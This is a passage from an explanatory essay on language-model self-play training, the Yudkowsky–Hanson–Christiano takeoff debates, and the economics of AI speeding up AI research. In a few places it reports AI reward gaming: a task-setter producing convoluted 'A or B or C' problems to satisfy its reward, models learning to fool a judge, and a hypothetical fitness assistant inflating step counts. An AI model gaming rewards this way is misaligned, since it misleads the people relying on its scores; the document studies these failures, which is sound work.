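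When R-Zero used one model to both pose and solve questions, the answers it treated as correct were less accurate from the start, and its performance peaked after one round. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it checks answers by running Python, so a wrong answer doesn't count as correct just because the model is confident in it. A follow-up to R-Zero, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), keeps the same loop but shows the Challenger a few human examples and selects medium-difficulty questions from both the human examples and the Challenger's own questions.

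### Learning to reason from small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a language model rather than a board-game program. The model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. It writes out its reasoning before each move and learns only from who wins. This is self-play in the original sense, with a real opponent and an undisputed result. Liu and colleagues wanted to see whether the model would become better at other kinds of reasoning, not whether it could master the games.

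Playing both sides creates a technical difficulty. One side may have an advantage, and the model would then get credit for its seat instead of its play. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average *b* of the results for each side of each game, and trains on the difference:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and A = R − b.

Here *R* is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. With random play at noughts and crosses, the first player averages about 0.30. Subtracting each side's average makes a win count for 0.70 if the model went first and 1.30 if it went second. Without these separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty thoughts before its moves, a failure that Liu and colleagues call "thinking collapse".

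After 400 steps of self-play training, Qwen3-4B's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached only 39.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues found examples of reasoning habits that might explain the transfer, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values, which are useful in both poker and mathematics.

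Another possible explanation is that any training that rewards reasoning to a definite answer helps a model fresh from pretraining, which has learned to continue text, not to answer questions. Kuhn poker alone raised the model's score to 43.4 per cent, nearly the full gain, and a three-card game seems unlikely to teach so much mathematics. The much smaller gain of 2.0 points for a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions fits this explanation. But a model that had already been trained to reason also reportedly improved, so the explanation probably doesn't account for everything.

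### Breaking and repairing software

Card games and short Python exercises contain little information about the outside world. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier "zero data" work in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They point out that someone who could only experiment with Python might learn every detail of the language but would never find out what real software projects are like. Unlike in Go, where everything worth knowing follows from the rules, much of what is worth knowing in software engineering depends on how people have chosen to build things.

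Their system practises on real software projects. It gets the code and the other software needed to run it, but no instructions for testing it and no descriptions of known bugs. One language model plays two roles. As the bug-injector, it works out how to run the project's tests, breaks the code, and then weakens the tests so that they no longer detect the bug. As the solver, it sees what was removed from the tests and has to repair the code.

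Before the solver starts, the system checks that the tests pass on the original code and fail on the broken version, and that every altered file contributes to the fault. It also deletes the project's history, where the solver could look up the original code. Before judging a repair, it restores the test files so the solver gains nothing by tampering with them. If a repair fails, the resulting code can become a new, more complicated bug.

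Wei and colleagues started with a code model from Meta with 32 billion weights. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Throughout training, the self-play model did better than a copy trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. The test problems were described in ordinary English, and the self-play model had seen no such descriptions during this training.

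When the researchers asked for bugs without specifying what kind, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and learned little from repairing them. It did better when they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes. A reward based only on whether the bug was valid worked nearly as well as the difficulty reward, which resembled Absolute Zero's. But training only on repairs, with bugs saved from an earlier run, was worse than full self-play. The task-setter therefore seems to have helped more by supplying a changing stream of bugs than by aiming at the right difficulty.

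The systems so far differ mainly in where the tasks come from and what decides whether an answer is right:

| System | Source of the tasks | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Translated problems and its own variations | Lean |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Human questions | Known answers |
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Python |
| R-Zero | A second copy of the model | The Solver's majority vote |
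| SPIRAL | The rules of three small games | The result of the game |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The model itself, in real software | Software tests |

### Why progress stalls

AlphaGo Zero was still improving after 40 days of training, but most self-play by language models levels off much sooner. In the most careful study of why, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues ran self-play for much longer than earlier groups had, using Lean to check proofs, and found that the task-setter had learned to game its reward.

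The task-setter was rewarded for problems that the solver proved only occasionally, which are easy to produce by making statements long and messy. By late in training, over 80 per cent of its problems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", which made them awkward to prove but not instructive. These problems met the formula's target for difficulty but no longer helped the solver with the problems that the researchers wanted it to solve.

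Bailey and colleagues instead had the task-setter write each new problem as a stepping stone to a particular unsolved one, and they added a third copy of the model, the Guide, to score each problem for relevance and clarity. The task-setter's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score. If the solver proves a problem in one of eight attempts, the difficulty reward is 0.875. The task-setter then earns 0.79 for a clear, relevant problem with a Guide score of 0.9, but only 0.09 for an equally difficult, convoluted one with a score of 0.1.

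The researchers used 3,323 problems and a theorem prover with 7 billion weights. To estimate where progress would end, they fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where *R* is the share of problems solved at least once after the model has written *C* answers. It starts at R₀ and levels off at *A*. C_mid is the point at which half the improvement has occurred, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The self-play system overtook the estimated limit of the best ordinary RL method within 80 rounds, and its own limit was 7 per cent higher. When the researchers left out half the data at random, the estimated limit varied by about 1.1 per cent, so the difference is probably real.

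After 200 rounds, the small model had also solved more of the problems than a version with 671 billion weights could solve in four attempts each. But by then the small model had made 1,600 attempts at each problem and had trained on the results. Its advantage over ordinary RL given similar computing, which is a fairer comparison, was modest. The score also counts problems from the training set, so it doesn't directly measure how well the model would do on new ones.

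Self-play needed a lot of human help to get this far. The prover had already been trained with large-scale RL on Lean proofs. The researchers looked through problems generated in a long trial run, noted the flaws, and wrote instructions telling the Guide to give problems with those flaws lower scores. They also had to choose the solver's training method carefully. With a common alternative, the solver's answers became so alike that it tended to prove a problem every time or never, which left the task-setter with almost no reward to learn from.

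Most other work still depends on an outside check because, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes, most researchers have chosen fields where one exists, such as code and mathematics. Several projects from 2026 try to extend self-play to other kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a pair of models to write and answer questions that require searching for information, and uses the search results as its source of outside information. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one model invents a visual question, another writes a program that draws the picture, and a third answers. *Hallucination Self-Play* trains a detector of false statements against a model that generates them. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that learns alongside the task-setter and the solver, so that they can practise on tasks with no definite answer, but it starts with preference examples that the designers supply, and the other models can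 learn to fool the judge.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

A model that improves by solving its own tasks may have acquired new abilities, or it may just be using its existing abilities more reliably. Yue and colleagues argue for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They studied RL with verifiable rewards, not self-play specifically, but the self-play systems above use much the same training.

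Their argument depends on giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate has risen from 5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one. Training has made the model more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

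Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Given enough attempts, the original models caught up with the RL-trained ones and often passed them. The trained models reasoned in ways that the original models already did some of the time. Six popular RL methods gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new reasoning patterns.

Whether finding a solution counts as a new ability depends on how rare the solution was before training. AlphaGo Zero's first network gave every legal move some probability, so in principle it could have played any of the later network's best games by luck. But with 250 possible moves per turn and 100 turns, the chance of playing one particular sequence would have been about one in 10²⁴⁰, which is too small to say that the network already had the ability. A solution that a language model finds once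 in 200 attempts is far more common. The experiments with repeated sampling show that much of the improvement from current RL comes from finding such solutions more reliably, but they don't show that RL can do nothing else.

Later work supports this reading. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues, claiming in its full title that RL with a planned progression of tasks can take a model beyond its starting point. Bailey and colleagues provide more specific evidence. In their comparison, self-play solved more problems than repeatedly drawing answers from the original model without further training. Easier problems along the way can raise a model's chance of solving a hard one from almost zero to a level high enough for it to learn from. Bailey and colleagues' results come from formal proofs, where the checker rejects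 wrong answers however persuasive they are, so the results may not carry over to other fields.

Wei and colleagues' objection to "zero data" rests on the difference between skill and knowledge. Practice against a checker can make a model better at applying the facts it has already learned, and it can uncover whatever follows from the checker's rules. But the model has to observe the world to learn the boiling point of a new compound or the habits of a particular company's programmers.

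### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, build their programme around that need for observation. They acknowledge that human data have given language models very general abilities, but argue that imitation can't take a model far beyond what people already know. They predict that the next generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. The Decoder, in *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, connects the essay to Sutton's "bitter lesson", his earlier argument for search and learning over built-in knowledge.

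Silver and Sutton want agents that differ from today's chatbots. An agent would learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations, and it would act in the world through computers, instruments or robots. It would plan using its own model of what its actions lead to, and it wouldn't have to reason in human language. Its reward would come from the measured consequences of its actions instead of a person's opinion of its proposal. A fitness assistant, for example, might earn its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's comments could change how much each of these counts.

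"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof as an early example of learning from experience. AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more. This supports the paper's claim that experience can soon outweigh human data. But AlphaProof works in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every proof perfectly, and it still needed the human proofs to get started.

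In a blog post, *Entry #3*, the software developer Gerard Sans accuses Silver and Sutton of passing over serious technical problems in their essay and describing machines in misleadingly human terms. His tone is harsher than his evidence warrants, but a supporter of the essay would have to solve some technical problems. One is choosing the reward. The boat that collected power-ups forever and the task-setter that wrote "A or B or C" both did exactly what their rewards encouraged. An assistant rewarded for a higher step count could do well by persuading the user to shake the phone. Letting the user adjust the reward helps only if the user notices that something is wrong.

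Learning from real-world experience is also slow. A Go program can play millions of games in days, but a fitness assistant has to wait weeks to see whether its advice worked. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this, but suggest that the delay could usefully limit how fast such agents improve themselves. Simulated worlds, which Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence plans to use, would be faster, but they restrict what an agent can learn, much as Python restricts Absolute Zero.

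### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a recent benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests systems on small interactive games they have never seen, without giving them instructions. Each system has to work out from a limited amount of play what its actions do and what counts as winning. The language models that take this test have been trained on a large part of human writing, but they have neither the rules nor millions of games to practise on. This is the reverse of AlphaZero's situation, since it had the rules and millions of practice games but no other information.

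People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported a score of 62.7 per cent for that model. The foundation used its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which is the same for every company's models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

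These scores show that a system with prior knowledge can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, though they don't show how much of the models' performance comes from pretraining, RL or the software around them. Someone who has seen many games will guess that a key opens a door and that a shrinking bar means time is running out. MuZero also had to discover how its games worked, but it started without such knowledge and needed the equivalent of ten years of play for each Atari game.

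## What do the breakthroughs imply for the pace of more general AI?

AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman play in three days, but only at Go. Within days of the paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were arguing about what this implied for AI that could do most kinds of work. They had debated the subject in 2008 on their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve so abruptly that it would overtake the rest of the world, an event the two called "foom". Hanson also expected AI to transform the economy, perhaps quickly, but through many systems and companies advancing together.

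### Yudkowsky's argument from Go

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by his research institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky disputed Hanson's view that progress depends mainly on accumulated knowledge and specialised components, and much less on "architecture", the basic design of a system. They had disagreed in the same way about human evolution. Yudkowsky attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to a better brain design, while Hanson attributed it to a one-time change that let humans accumulate culture.

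AlphaGo Zero was trained without the Go knowledge that humans had accumulated over centuries, yet it played better than the versions that had used it. This counts against Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge prevents sudden gains because a new system needs time to acquire it. AlphaGo Zero was also simpler than its predecessors and came from a single laboratory, whereas Hanson's view implies that a company would need components from many others, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead.

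Yudkowsky also emphasised speed, saying that Go programs went from never seriously challenging professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. His case for foom had mostly concerned AI that improves itself. No Go program had done that, so he concluded that very fast gains might not require it. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo's progress.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise alone, and that AlphaGo Zero was far from general. He expected Hanson to fall back on the claim that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn, however fast an AI can think. He wanted people to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because he thought being wrong about it could be fatal.

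The point about knowledge is well supported for Go, where KataGo's built-in knowledge of the game made training only about 2.6 times more efficient. The point about speed is weaker, because programs given a four-stone handicap had been beating professionals since 2012.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that the important question was how fast one system's abilities could grow compared with everyone else's, across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as another of the many simple, general tools programmers already had that far exceed human ability, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Decades of such tools had not produced anything close to general AI, and he estimated that general AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

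He thought this was because most useful software combines so many simple tools that managing the complexity becomes the main problem. In another post about the Go programs, he compared firms with nations. One secret innovation can put a firm's product far ahead, while a nation's economy grows steadily because it draws on many innovations. He thought a Go program was like a product, and an AI that could do most jobs was like a nation.

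Hanson accepted Yudkowsky's point that if a few simple tools were ever enough for nearly every task, the team that found the last one might gain an enormous advantage. He doubted that they would be enough, but agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong. So their disagreement is about how much complexity broad competence requires. Hanson had the stronger argument here, because one success at one game is weak evidence on that question.

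### How lumpy is progress?

When Hanson returned to the subject the following spring, he called progress "lumpy" if much of it comes from a few large advances, and compared AlphaGo Zero to a large earthquake. One large earthquake shouldn't change anyone's estimate of earthquakes in general by much, though two such advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

He also proposed a test based on citations. A paper's citation count divided by the average for its field and year has almost the same distribution in most fields, so a paper with five times the average is about equally rare whether that average is 10 citations or 50. Hanson reasoned that if advances in machine learning were unusually large, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. He expected no such pattern but did not analyse the data himself.

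Hanson acknowledged that the test would fail if citations depended only on how a paper ranks within its field, because every field would then look alike whatever the size of its advances, but he thought this unlikely. One of his readers raised a more serious problem. Many small improvements led to the first atomic bomb, but the explosive yield stayed at zero until it jumped to 22 kilotons. Research can therefore advance in small steps while its results arrive all at once. AlphaGo Zero itself combined the existing techniques of residual networks, tree search and policy iteration.

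### What happened after 2017

Yudkowsky had suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason would be Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. On 25 October 2017, about a week after the paper appeared, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released the code for Leela Zero, a nearly exact copy that still had to be trained. Expertise was evidently not much of a barrier, but computing power was, since Leela Zero's volunteers needed many months to approach what DeepMind had done in days. Even so, Facebook had its own superhuman program in 2018. This fits Hanson's picture of innovations spreading quickly, but it happened because DeepMind chose to publish, and a laboratory that kept its method secret might have stayed ahead for longer.

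Language models support each man on a different point. They became general by absorbing human writing, which supports Hanson's belief that accumulated knowledge is important. But a single kind of network learned to translate, write programs and answer questions, without anyone assembling thousands of specialised parts. During the 2017 exchange, a reader suggested that Yudkowsky's view would gain support if AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complex. Language models come fairly close to this, though the finished products add search tools, further training and other software.

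They also count against the assumption Yudkowsky wanted people to watch. Human knowledge turned out to be essential, but a model could absorb much of it in a single training run, so needing it slowed AI less than Hanson had expected. His estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

Self-play spread slowly to mathematics and programming. AlphaProof's silver-medal result in mathematics came nearly seven years after AlphaGo Zero, and language models that set their own programming tasks followed in 2025. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training therefore show only how long training takes once researchers have a suitable task, a reliable reward and a working method, and finding those for mathematics and code took years.

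### Christiano's case for smooth progress

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the leading defender of gradual progress is now Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, before anyone builds AGI itself. The worse version would already transform the world.

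In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19 per cent a year for four years, several times the world economy's current rate.

In his 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave two reasons to expect smooth progress. Large jumps are rare where many people are already making steady progress, and problems worth a lot of money attract many people. He presented these as tendencies, not laws. On this view, a leap in Go is not very surprising, because mostly hobbyists and small university groups had worked on it, but a leap in a crowded and profitable field would be surprising.

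Yudkowsky replied that investors may not recognise the right field in time. Someone who wanted fast animals would have bred cheetahs and ignored early humans, because human intelligence was no help in a race until people could build vehicles. AGI might likewise develop from research that looks unprofitable until very late. Christiano answered that the analogy leaves out the most important early use of AI, which is speeding up research. Even a mediocre AI would be valuable for this long before AI could outdo people at everything, and investors would notice.

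### Testing the views on EfficientZero and the Olympiad

EfficientZero learned Atari games from two hours of play, while MuZero Reanalyze had used about 500 times as much. Yudkowsky thought this might flatly refute Christiano's view. But the comparison was misleading, because MuZero Reanalyze had also reached much higher scores. A fair comparison would use the amount of play MuZero Reanalyze needed to match EfficientZero's scores.

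The writer Gwern Branwen estimated the gain at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the previous year had brought a twofold improvement and the year before that a fourfold one, so another fourfold gain was not unusual. He also suspected that DeepMind had not made learning from so little data a priority. The best earlier program came from a small academic group, and EfficientZero combined a similar way of predicting future states with MuZero's search. DeepMind published a similar method almost immediately afterwards. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and conceded the point to Christiano.

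The fourfold estimate remains a guess. EfficientZero's first author told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured it systematically, and Christiano suspected that the true factor was larger. The case was also a weak test of the main disagreement, because even if the jump had been enormous, Christiano could reasonably have replied that few people were working on the problem, and Yudkowsky could have answered that AGI might also come from a neglected field.

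They had more success agreeing on a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. They measured the stakes in bits, the base-two logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasts:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky if an AI won gold,

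log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano if none did.

Yudkowsky won when an experimental OpenAI language model reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who reports that the model worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. AlphaProof had needed Lean and several days. Wei adds that the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology", though this is OpenAI's own description.

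Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent. But he also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate. After one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, someone who had trusted the two equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano thought that could be too much for a forecast that neither had studied carefully.

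### Does enthusiasm speed up progress?

If progress depends on the people and money a field attracts, excitement about one breakthrough could help bring about the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include such a loop in their models of AI progress. More capable AI brings in larger budgets, which pay for more chips, data and researchers, who make AI more capable. They note that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. Enthusiasm can therefore fund research before there is any useful product.

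*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a related loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors made growth explosive within six years. But this loop requires AI to produce things of value. Investors may be enthusiastic before it does, and they can also lose that enthusiasm.

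Cunningham and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what extra enthusiasm would be worth. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given level. This efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while research effort, including both staff and computing, has also grown about threefold. The long-run return to research is then

r = g_A / g_R = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1,

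where g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R that of research effort. With a return of 1, a wave of enthusiasm that permanently doubled research effort would eventually make algorithms twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. At a threefold yearly rate, that is worth seven or eight months of progress. Money spent on larger training runs would add to this.

Leela Zero is probably the clearest example of enthusiasm causing progress. Volunteers typically had more than 500 computers connected to the project because they wanted an open copy of AlphaGo Zero. The evidence that enthusiasm sped up general AI is much less clear. The excitement over Go drew people and money to AI, but some of those people worked on games and robots, while the most general systems came from language modelling. Without the Go matches, those researchers might have done something more useful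 or never entered the field.

A rise in spending before a rise in capabilities doesn't prove that enthusiasm causes progress, because better chips could cause both, and investors may be good at anticipating progress. Stronger evidence would come from funding changes unrelated to the technology, such as those caused by a general rise in interest rates. If laboratories that lost funding for such reasons then fell behind, that would suggest enthusiasm does cause progress.

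Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how AI companies' financing costs change as their models improve. They also suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much staff and computing each team gets, to measure how much progress the money buys. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. The same questions matter when public opinion turns against AI. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

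### Self-play and automated AI research

Yudkowsky's larger argument was about AI that improves AI, which AlphaGo Zero did not do. Its network improved, but people wrote the search and the training program, and neither changed during the run. AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, and this creates a loop that resembles self-play:

| | Self-play at Go | AI doing AI research |
|---|---|---|
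| What improves | The network | Algorithms, and through them the next model |
| What finds improvements | Tree search | Models that propose and run experiments |
| What judges them | The rules of Go | Test scores, training runs and people |
| Time per turn | About six minutes | Months for a new model |
| Limit | Perfect play | Unknown overall, low for some parts |

The nearest equivalent to the result of a game is a measurement of how well a new algorithm works. Suppose a model rewrites part of a training program, and the new version reaches the same accuracy in 80 hours instead of 100 on the same chips. A computer can check this improvement without human judgement. It is also easy to check whether new code runs a finished model faster.

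Other research has no such referee. A new network design may work well in a small experiment and fail in a large one, so a reliable test can take as much computing as a full training run. Researchers also can't measure which questions are worth asking. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. They think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow areas such as software and mathematics than across all the abilities that matter to the economy. Models can also learn to score well on a test without doing the intended task, as happened with some of the rewards in self-play.

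In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano hoped that powerful AI would resemble AlphaGo Zero, because researchers could then use the same kind of system to test ways of keeping powerful AI aligned with human aims.

### What slows each turn

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the research loop with three quantities: how much a more capable AI raises research productivity, how long this takes, and how much harder further improvements become. The delay was extremely short in Go self-play, where AlphaGo Zero tested a new network about 700 times in its three-day run, or about once every six minutes. A new language model takes months to prepare, train and test, although a better algorithm can start helping researchers sooner.

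Experiments take up much of that time and most of the computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If ideas become plentiful but chips do not, researchers will have to wait for chips to test them on. The evidence on how far extra labour can replace computing for experiments is inconclusive.

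Progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. If training requires two kinds of computation, and A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose both kinds take the same amount of computing. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing needed falls only to 55 per cent. Even if that part needed no computing at all, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". Some parts also have natural limits. For example, chip code that already runs at half the theoretical maximum speed can only get twice as fast.

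Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern continues, automated researchers could discover better algorithms and still have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them. AlphaGo Zero's loop faced few of these obstacles, because DeepMind had enough chips for the whole run and the rules supplied a correct result for every game.

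### How fast is AI improving now?

If AI had started to speed up AI research substantially, general measures of AI should show progress accelerating. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019 overall.

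METR corrected its method in March and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which makes this apparent acceleration less clear. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimates a recent doubling time of 4.2 months on a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires an 80 per cent success rate. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and by May its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already at least that high. The measure can therefore no longer show whether progress in the best models is accelerating.

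The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, leaves more room for scores to rise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. It reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The best score therefore sped up once, around the time that developers began training models to reason with RL, and has grown fairly steadily since.

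Growth in computing and better algorithms can roughly account for the steady part of the index's rise. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which together is equivalent to 12 to 15 times as much computing per year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points each time computing grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or 15 points for each tenfold increase. That implies a rise of 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has risen. This is only a rough check, because the 6.5 comes from the same index and companies have published little about the computing used since 2024.

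### Is the research loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Progress could be steady now and still be close to speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition is

r × ε_(R,C) × ε_(C,A) > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, ε_(R,C) is how much one extra index point raises research effort, and ε_(C,A) is how strongly better algorithms raise the index. With *r* = 1 and ε_(C,A) = 6.5, the threshold for ε_(R,C) is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

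Suppose someone makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient, which raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, that increase raises research productivity by about 1 per cent, which eventually makes algorithms another 1 per cent more efficient. Each gain is then as large as the one before. If each point had a larger effect on research, the gains would grow, and if it had a smaller effect, they would shrink.

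The actual effect seems to be weaker. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over 16 index points, the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, and get about 9 per cent per point. That makes the product about 0.56. On these numbers, the loop eventually turns an initial gain of 1 per cent into about 2.3 per cent, but it can't sustain an acceleration. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required roughly a tenfold gain in productivity.

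Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would reduce the product to 0.28. But nine per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point.

The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of threefold yearly progress in algorithms, but they also list a tenfold estimate that counts every stage of training. The tenfold estimate would raise *r* to about 2.1 and the product to 1.2, above the threshold. However, research effort may also be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.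 If total effort were also growing tenfold a year, *r* would fall back to 1.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose". They say they are least certain about how strongly more capable models speed up algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought such an acceleration unlikely. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent.

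Better data would have to come from the laboratories, which know how much they spend on coding agents and what those agents contribute. OpenAI has published some of this. In a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But the chart measures only spending, which could have risen because the agents had become more useful, because researchers were trying out a new model, or because that model was more expensive to run.
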